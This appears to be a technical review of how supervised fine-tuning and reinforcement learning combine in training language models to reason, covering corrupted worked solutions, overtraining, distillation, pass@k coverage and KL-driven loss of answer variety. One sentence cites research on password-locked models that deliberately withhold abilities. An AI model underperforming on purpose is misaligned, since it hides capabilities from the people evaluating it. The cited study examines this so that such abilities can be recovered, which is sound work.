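Since the examples were all Countdown solutions, they might have taught Llama something specific to the puzzle. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues selected general mathematical documents from the web, some that showed the behaviours and others that hardly did. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers, then continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After RL on Countdown, the version trained on the behaviours performed about as well as Qwen, while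 the control version improved only a little. The same model rewrote both sets, so that model's general style can't explain the difference.

These experiments compare starting points for RL, so they don't show how far SFT alone would have taken Llama. They also cover only one puzzle and two small models. But changing Llama's starting behaviour changed the outcome of identical RL. This is much stronger evidence that starting behaviour matters than the original comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways.

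### Worked solutions with deliberate errors

The wrong examples in that study may have had mostly sound content, because a failed attempt at Countdown can still contain correct sums and accurate remarks that a total is too high. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into the reasoning itself in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

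To make the errors realistic, they sorted 601 wrong answers from a trial RL run. Six kinds of error covered 93.51% of them:

- miscalculating a result
- introducing a number from nowhere
- using the wrong operation
- putting a number from the problem in the wrong place
- adding a needless step
- leaving out a necessary step

A program then inserted one kind of error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, the correct solution multiplies 12 students by 3/2 to get 18, and the version with the wrong operation computes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. Some datasets combined wrong reasoning with the right final answer, or right reasoning with a wrong final answer. Misra and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions, which gave 361 configurations, including one without errors.

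A test problem counted as solved if at least one of two answers was correct. Accuracy was 43.61% after SFT on correct solutions and averaged 13.80% after SFT on solutions that were all corrupted. GRPO, which used the original problems and rewarded only correct answers, then raised accuracy to 60.71% for the model trained on correct solutions. At every level of corruption, average accuracy after GRPO was within half a percentage point of that figure.

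In the worst configuration, accuracy after SFT was almost zero, 43.57 points below that of the model trained on correct solutions. Yet after GRPO, no configuration was more than 1.83 points below that model. This recovery seems inconsistent with the hard graphs, where RL never began to improve the model. RL probably succeeded here because the damage was shallow. Datasets with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer were the most harmful on average, and a model trained on them could still work out the solution before writing a different number at the end. RL would then have only one habit to undo, and undoing it on a few problems would help on all of them. An accuracy of 0.04% over two attempts also implies about one success in 5,000 rollouts. At that rate, 40,000 training steps with eight rollouts each would produce about 64 successes.

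Misra and colleagues then removed nearly all the content from the examples. Each example now asked for the sum of two numbers and gave one line of reasoning and then the answer, in the same layout as the GSM8K solutions. In the corrupted version, the sums were wrong (for example, 655 + 115 = 26).

| Examples used for SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
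| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

In the same study, SFT on correct solutions reached 43.61% and GRPO alone reached 35.00%. The comparison is unequal because only SFT had the worked solutions. But adding eight wrong sums nearly doubled GRPO's result, even though they contain no information about how to solve a GSM8K problem. So the low score of GRPO alone was not due to a lack of correct solutions to imitate.

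Some of the gap in the table may reflect correct solutions that the grader rejected. An answer counted only if it appeared in exactly the right form at the end of the text, and the model trained with GRPO alone wrote badly formatted solutions. When Misra and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the test set, and models trained from the other starting points scored less than ten percentage points higher. The GRPO-only model could evidently solve most of the problems, but not reliably in the required form.

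The 8.37-point gap between the two sets of eight sums deserves little weight. There is no obvious reason for wrong sums to teach a layout better than correct ones, so the gap suggests that results from so few examples vary considerably. The broader pattern is more reliable, because Misra and colleagues also tried sets of 16 to 256 sums, both correct and wrong, and all of them led to higher accuracy after GRPO than the correct GSM8K solutions did.

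Accuracy after SFT hardly predicted accuracy after GRPO. The correlation was between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of attempts allowed, and was never statistically significant. This is partly because the GSM8K configurations all ended with such similar accuracy that there was little variation to predict. The result shows GRPO could repair these particular errors, but it doesn't establish that the quality of supervised examples never matters.

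Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions did worse than the sums because detailed examples and longer training left the model less able to explore. Their experiment changed the content and the number of examples together, so it can't separate their effects. SFT on eight full GSM8K solutions would have been a useful control.

### What the examples have to supply

Eight examples of a layout were enough to help OLMo because it could do much of the mathematics but didn't present it in a form that earned reward. Llama's empty and placeholder examples also had the layout of a reasoned answer, but they made almost no difference because Llama needed a procedure, which was to try a combination, notice that it failed and try another.

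In both cases, the useful examples showed a kind of output that the base model rarely produced but could complete correctly once it started. RL could then sample many such outputs and reward the ones with correct content, so the examples didn't need to be correct. The same mechanism can explain why SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs was enough to make RL work on NarrativeQA.

Teaching a model the right format is not enough if it can't produce the right content. For example, eight wrong six-digit codes could teach a model to write six digits but would not help RL find the right digits. Similarly, a correct layout would not have helped OLMo much on GSM8K if it had been unable to do arithmetic. Misra and colleagues tested only one small model on fairly easy problems, so their results don't show how much correct content a model would need on problems near the limit of its ability.

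Good demonstrations remain the safer choice when available. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a few good demonstrations were more reliable than RL at restoring abilities that models had learned to withhold.

### When SFT makes RL less effective

Unsuitable examples can remove behaviours that RL would otherwise have strengthened. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen on the empty reasoning examples, it stopped using the checking and backtracking that had helped it on Countdown. The examples harmed Qwen because it already had these behaviours, while Llama did about as well with the examples as without them.

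Too much SFT can have a similar effect even when the examples are good. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples and compared the model after 2 passes through the data with the model after 32. They then applied the same GRPO training to both and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks and three from other subjects:

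| Starting point for GRPO | Average score before GRPO | Average score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes of SFT, then the remedy | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model with 32 passes was slightly better before RL and clearly worse after it. RL still improved this model, by 4.9 points instead of 7.9, so "fails" in the title means a smaller gain rather than no gain. The case is also extreme, because Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, a standard way to limit the growth of a network's weights, to show the full effect of overtraining.

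They argue that the model lost *plasticity*, the ability to change usefully in response to further training. One sign was that the entropy of its next-token distribution averaged 0.184 after 2 passes but only 0.024 after 32. If the entropies are in natural units and every token were a choice between two options, the less likely option would have a probability of about 4.5% in the first model and 0.4% in the second. The second model's rollouts would differ much less, so GRPO would have fewer alternatives to compare. Consistent with this, extra attempts on a mathematics benchmark raised the share of problems solved by 15.3 points after 2 passes but only 11.2 after 32.

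Low entropy does not fully explain the failure, because the gradients did not vanish. During RL, the overtrained model had much larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a sharper parameter landscape, in which small changes to the weights have large effects on the output. SFT had also moved some weights very far from their values in the base model, and RL made only small changes by comparison. Successive gradients may have pointed in conflicting directions, which would explain why large gradients moved the weights so little. Adam rescales the gradients, so conflicting updates would largely cancel out, however large the gradients were.

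The remedy, which Liu and colleagues call Rejuvenation, changes the overtrained model in two steps before RL. It first averages each of the model's weights with the corresponding weight in the base model. It then finds the tokens where SFT changed the model's entropy most, estimates which neurons contributed most to the model's confidence in them, and resets those neurons to their base values. By default, it chooses the top 1% of neurons for each selected token.

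Most of the gain came from averaging, which alone raised the score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0. The reset added another 0.5. Resetting the top 4% instead of the top 1% lowered the score to 15.6. Liu and colleagues chose 1% by comparing settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the results, so the extra half point is weak evidence that the reset helps.

The remedy also gave the model a much lower score before RL, 5.4 instead of 10.0, so the score after SFT was again a poor guide to what RL would achieve. However, a developer who still has the model from the second pass gains little from the remedy. RL from that model gave an average of 20.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7 after the remedy. The remedy did better only on the other subjects, with 15.3 compared with 14.1.

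Results on a customer-service task were less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle requests to a simulated shop, using a larger model's conversations for SFT. After RL, the moderately trained model succeeded on 78.3% of the shop tasks, the overtrained one on 70.3% and the repaired one on 77.0%. But on airline tasks, which were not part of the SFT data, the overtrained model did best, with 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the repaired model and 16.1% for the moderately trained one.

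## Mathematics problems and a stronger model's solutions

Supervised examples can also contain solutions that the model could not have found by itself, usually generated by a stronger model. The best-known comparison of this kind of SFT with RL is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. It trained one with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other with only SFT, on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

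| Benchmark | After RL | After SFT on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer among 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The RL-trained model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model of the same size, so RL did not stall here. But SFT did better on every benchmark, with a lead of 25.6 points on single attempts at AIME.

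RL did worse with smaller models. DeepSeek's early RL runs on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A Qwen model of the same size reached 55.5% after SFT on R1's answers.

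### A teacher that learned through RL

DeepSeek-R1 acquired much of its ability through RL. RL alone raised the AIME score of a sister model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the Qwen model. R1 started from the same base and went through SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, more SFT and more RL.

The comparison is therefore between RL on a small model and RL on a much larger one whose answers the small model then copied. It is useful to a developer who has access to R1, but it leaves out the cost of training R1, and a developer trying to build the strongest model has no teacher to copy. It also can't show that the SFT loss is better than the RL objective, because only SFT had R1's solutions.

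DeepSeek did not apply RL to the distilled models, although it expected RL could improve them substantially. The figures don't show why RL alone did worse than distillation. The Qwen model may have been unable to produce the solutions it needed, or may have produced them too rarely for RL to make them reliable.

### Counting problems solved in many attempts

Pass@$k$ helps to distinguish these explanations. For a set of problems, it is the share solved by at least one of $k$ sampled answers.

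Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each in 10% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@7 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 52% | 99.5% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL made the model much better at answering on the first attempt, yet the base model overtakes it at $k = 7$. To estimate pass@$k$ for a real problem, researchers sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ include a correct one:

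$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@$k$ for Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after RL. The RL models scored higher on the mathematics benchmarks at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same on programming tasks and mathematics problems with images, though most of the models tested on these had some SFT before RL.

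Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO themselves, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

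By step 150, the model had made most of its improvement on the test problems, and pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, test pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.4. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. The later part of this run looks like overfitting, so it is weak evidence about RL on a large and varied set of problems.

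The early loss also did not always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500. The base model already scored 96.2% on MATH-500, so there was little room for a difference in either direction.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

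They also measured how probable the RL model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions were typical of what the base model was most likely to write. However, this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions had a much higher pass@$k$ than its base model at every $k$ tested, so it solved problems that the base model had failed in the same number of attempts. As in DeepSeek's experiment, though, the solutions came from a far larger model. They may have been new to the smaller model but easy for R1's own base model to produce. If so, the process transferred solutions from one model to another without RL creating any new ones.

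A high pass@256 is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct answer from 256 attempts. Unit tests can do this for a program, but a student with a mathematics question has no such check, so the RL model would be much more useful to them. Yue and colleagues used pass@$k$ to measure what a model could do, and a drop in pass@$k$ matters most for further training, because RL can only reinforce what the model still samples.

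### Why rare solutions become rarer

In the example with two problems, the second could simply have stayed at 10%. RL has no reason to lower the success rate on a problem just because it is hard. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the loss to interference between problems, which all share the same weights. If a small update with learning rate $\eta$ uses answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

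$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The dot product is positive when the same change in the weights makes both answers more likely. Rewarding one answer then also makes the other more likely, as when a model trained on small graphs learned to search large ones. When the dot product is negative, rewarding one answer makes the other less likely. Most successful rollouts come from problems that the base model often solves, so these problems determine most of the updates, and the rarely solved problems produce too few successes to offset them.

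Suppose a model can reason in ordinary language or by writing code. Language solves 80% of the problems, code solves the other 20%, and one logit shared by all problems sets the probability of using code, initially 0.3. RL lowers that logit because language earns more reward on average. By the time the probability of code has fallen to 0.001, pass@1 has risen from 62% to 80%, while pass@8 has dropped from 98.8% to 80.2%. The model has adopted a constant policy for choosing a method, much as GPT-2 may have done with negative text. SFT on correct solutions to all the problems would settle at 20% code, so the model would keep both methods.

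Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes write code when solving a problem. Reasoning in ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During RL, the models gradually stopped using code, and they did worse on the Minerva problems they had solved with code.

To measure interference more generally, Nguyen and colleagues had the base model write four answers to each training problem and tracked the probability of the correct ones during RL. That probability fell steadily. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. On MATH-500, RL improved accuracy mostly on problems where the base model gave correct solutions a high probability. On the problems where accuracy fell, the base model had given correct solutions a lower probability.

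The trained model may have learned to write different correct solutions, so a fall in the probability of the base model's solutions doesn't prove that it can solve fewer problems. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run and found that interference on the test problems correlated strongly with the change in pass@128. It is hard to tell from this correlation whether interference caused the change, because both quantities depend on how likely the model is to solve the same test problems and would move together whatever made the correct solutions less likely.

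### A remedy that leaves out the easy problems

Nguyen and colleagues provide a better test with an intervention called SELF, which trains only on problems that the model gets wrong with greedy decoding. This keeps already easy problems from dominating the updates.

SELF also reverses the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving barely affects it. If the base model gives a rare solution with probability 0.01 and the policy drops it entirely, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about one hundred-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. This may be why a KL penalty with that coefficient did not preserve the base model's solutions in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where pass@128 was much lower with the penalty than without it. The reversed divergence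 averages over the base model's answers and grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any of them approaches zero. In practice, SELF adds SFT on answers written by the base model.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | After GRPO | After SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.9 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| AIME 2024, many attempts | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 7.0 | 14.1 | 14.6 |
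| AIME 2025, many attempts | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 59.7 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, many attempts | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Minerva, one attempt | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Minerva, 256 attempts | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |

SELF kept nearly all of GRPO's improvement in pass@1. With many attempts per problem, SELF solved more problems than GRPO in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, and more than the base model in 9 of them. GRPO solved fewer than the base model in 10. These results support the idea that easy problems crowd out hard ones, but SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

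SELF's gains over the base model also seem to conflict with the view that RL can never expand the set of problems a model can solve. With the same model and nearly the same RL, coverage rose or fell depending on the training problems.

### Lucky guesses

A model can get credit for a mathematics problem by guessing the final answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing also favours the base model in this comparison, because its answers are more varied and cover more of the possible numbers.

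To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Each model had solved 25 such problems, and the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems and the RL model for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model still overtook the RL model on these. Among the hardest of the 18, they found sound solutions by the base model to five of the six problems they could judge, and by the RL model to four of six.

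Their standard for a sound solution may have been lenient. In one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so the final answer is right. The model's equation was correct, but a strict marker would not have accepted the working.

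The programming results are more convincing because a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The base model overtook the RL model at large $k$ on these problems too, so guessing probably exaggerates the effect on AIME without being its main cause.

### Longer runs and newly solved problems

*ProRL* (2025) reported that longer RL runs can raise pass@$k$ above the base model's. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the study attributes losses of coverage to too little RL and to overspecialised pre-training. In the table of GRPO steps above, more training lowered pass@256, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the number of steps is a poor measure of how much data a model has to learn from. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to only 1.6 passes through its training data, whereas Yue and colleagues' 450 steps amounted to about 29.

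*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during RL, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, declines on other problems increasingly offset these gains. RL can therefore teach a model to solve new problems even while the total number it can solve falls. In another experiment, restricting the updates to very hard problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which agrees with the results of SELF.

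Counting newly solved problems can overstate the effect of training, because the base model might have solved some of them with more attempts. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would then have a 23% chance of solving it in another 256 attempts without any training. The fair baseline for newly solved problems is therefore a second set of attempts by the base model.

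*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. The model keeps its ability to solve easy problems, and it has no ability to lose on problems it can't solve at all. In a simplified model with two ways of answering, RL can settle on the wrong one before sampling the rare correct one, which then becomes even rarer. The paper's proposed remedy aims to preserve what the base model can already do. The paper leaves the discovery of new solutions to methods such as distillation and curricula of increasing difficulty.

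*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports a narrower version of Yue and colleagues' view. It concludes that RL changed which answers a model gave but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. That would explain how a model could perform better without gaining new arithmetic abilities, but it doesn't rule out that RL teaches a model to combine steps in new ways.

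*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the view that RL can go beyond the base model, and argues for training on a curriculum of problems. In the graph-search experiments, easier graphs made the hard ones learnable, which illustrates how a curriculum could work without worked solutions. Together, the results suggest that RL on a fixed set of problems usually makes known solutions more reliable and rare ones somewhat less likely, and that the model can find new solutions when success on some problems carries over to others.

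### Worked solutions inside RL

If SFT can supply missing solutions and RL can make them reliable, a developer might want to combine them. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) introduced ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on worked solutions to the hardest questions. LUFFY instead adds a stronger model's solutions to GRPO's groups, much as the web-agent experiment did with GPT-5.5's successful attempts.

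Papers on these mixtures reported better results than SFT followed by RL. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the comparisons used faulty SFT. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into parts and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Because of a bug, DeepSpeed, a widely used library, passed only the first part's gradient to the optimiser when the optimiser ran on the CPU. Training then ignored most of each batch without producing an error message.

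A second bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave every part of the batch the same weight, even though some parts contained many more answer tokens than others. SFT with both bugs averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. Fixing only the OpenRLHF bug raised the average to 49.1, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the SFT scores they were compared with.

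Limozin and colleagues then compared corrected SFT and RL with five mixtures. All started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same set of about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | How it uses the worked solutions | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | as training examples | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | as training examples before RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
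| SRFT | optimises both losses on every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | switches between SFT and GRPO according to the model's success rate | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | has the model continue from the opening of a solution | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | adds solutions to GRPO's groups | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | alternates SFT and RL | 48.8 | 56.2 |

On mathematics, SFT followed by GRPO beat the best of the five mixtures by 3.8 points, and SFT alone beat three of them. Even with 50 steps of GRPO instead of 500, the two-stage method beat every mixture on mathematics while using less computation. But on the other subjects, SRFT beat the two-stage method by 2.6 points.

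The comparison has some weaknesses. The mixtures' scores, except ReLIFT's, come from the papers that proposed them. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, it averaged 46.3 on mathematics instead of the published 50.1, but they ran it only once. Both bugs and settings affected the scores. SRFT's developers had used a learning rate ten times lower for their SFT baseline, and changing this and the other settings raised the baseline's average from 48.3 to 53.8. Tuning the mixtures equally carefully might improve them too.

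The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that had seen less mathematics in pre-training. On a subset of the benchmarks, SFT averaged 33.9, SFT followed by GRPO 43.7, and the best mixture 21.5. After SFT, the model already earned about 60% of the available reward when GRPO began, while the mixtures started near zero and improved slowly. LUFFY's reward stayed almost flat for 500 steps. Varied rewards within a group were again not enough. A model that almost never succeeds by itself has to learn the whole procedure from the worked solutions, and it learned faster with SFT than with the mixtures.

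Some of the Llama gap may come from the prompts. Earlier studies gave Llama a simplified prompt because it could not follow the full one, but Limozin and colleagues found that it could after SFT that worked properly.

DeepSeek left open whether RL can still improve a model after SFT on R1's solutions, and these results show that it can. RL added 4.8 points on mathematics for Qwen and 9.8 points for Llama. SFT followed by RL is not guaranteed to succeed, however, since Liu and colleagues found that excessive SFT reduces how much RL can improve the model.

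The comparison assumes that a worked solution is available for every problem. A method such as ReLIFT, which needs solutions only for the hardest questions, could still be worthwhile when solutions are expensive.

When no solutions are available, a model can sometimes get past a hard problem by using its own mistakes. Tang and colleagues developed a method called LTE for problems on which every rollout in a group fails. It adds the wrong final answers to the prompt as answers to avoid and has the model try again. Any correct solutions replace some of the failed rollouts in the group, and the model learns to produce them from the original prompt.

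With Qwen3-8B-Base, LTE beat ordinary GRPO by 5.0 points in pass@1 and 10.0 points in pass@$k$, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. LTE also beat drawing extra rollouts without the hints, by 7.3 and 10.0 points, so extra rollouts alone did not explain the improvement. The software-repair method, which showed a model its earlier attempts, used the same idea.

A version of LTE with an added entropy term also beat LUFFY, by 2.4 points in pass@1 and 2.2 in pass@$k$, although LUFFY used a stronger model's solutions. LUFFY makes poor use of those solutions, so this result does not show that hints are as good as worked solutions. Comparing LTE with SFT on the same solutions followed by RL would be a harder test.

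## Tasks with several correct answers

A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, so a model whose answers have lost variety can still score well on it. The loss matters more when a user wants several good answers, such as different molecules for a chemist to test or ten poems that don't all sound alike. RL can reward all the good answers equally and still produce a model that gives only one of them.

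### One step with two correct answers

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Each answer has its own logit, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The expected reward is 0.4, so the advantage is +0.6 for A and B and −0.4 for the wrong answer. The exact RL gradient on an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage. For SFT on equal numbers of A and B, the gradient is the answer's share of the data minus its probability.

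| Answer | Probability | RL gradient | SFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +0.18 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.6 |

As in the earlier example of loss of variety, RL widens the lead of the more common answer, A, while SFT lets the rarer answer, B, catch up. If training follows the exact gradient, SFT ends with each answer at 50%. Under RL, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 3 to about 8 when the model is right 90% of the time, and to about 24 at 99%, where B has a probability of about 4%.

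SFT had an advantage here because its dataset contained B as often as A. A fairer control is SFT on the model's own correct answers, three quarters of which are A. The trained model would then produce 75% A and 25% B, the same ratio as before training.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes where training would end. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

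$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The penalised objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\,[\ln Z - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)]$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes $Z$:

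$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio of 3 to 1 at any penalty strength. If A scores 0.1 more than B and $\beta = 0.02$, the exponential is $e^5$, or about 148, and the ratio becomes about 445 to 1. Small gaps like this are likely with a reward model, since it will seldom give two good poems exactly the same score.

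*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be far too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than $10^{43}$.

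### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) is the source of that last figure. They argue that the best policy under the usual objective often has little variety, so RL would lose variety even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computation.

They checked the formula in small simulations. In one, the reference policy covered two groups of good answers. The more familiar group had a log-probability of about −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, while the less familiar group had a log-probability of about −5.95 and a reward of 1. The formula gives both the same probability when $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the trained policy did switch from one group to the other between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. The formula also gives the size of the preference:

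| $\beta$ | Ratio in the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the higher-scoring answer |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion to 1 for the higher-scoring answer |

The policy therefore gives varied answers only in a narrow range of $\beta$, and where that range lies depends on the answers being compared. In another simulation, two answers earned the same reward, but the reference policy gave one of them 15 times as often as the other, and RL did not change this ratio.

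Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers, while forward KL, which SELF used, averages over the reference model's answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL led to a single style of solution and training with forward KL led to several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL.

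GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast between the two directions of KL divergence comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. A flexible enough distribution can match both peaks under either direction. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio.

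Their formulas also show that the direction of the KL divergence can matter a lot when rewards differ. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.02$, the best policy gives the higher-reward answer 148 times as often as the other under reverse KL, but only about 10 times as often under forward KL.

The direction of the KL penalty also affects how easily training can recover an answer that the policy has almost stopped giving. As in SELF, forward KL pulls much harder towards such answers than reverse KL does. This could explain the results in *The Choice of Divergence* even if both penalties have the same best policy. In the final version of their paper (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues list the type of penalty among the factors that determine the best policy.

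### Extra reward for rarer answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the best policy gives all good answers equally often. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch it picks as an anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model finds most probable, and replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with

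$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

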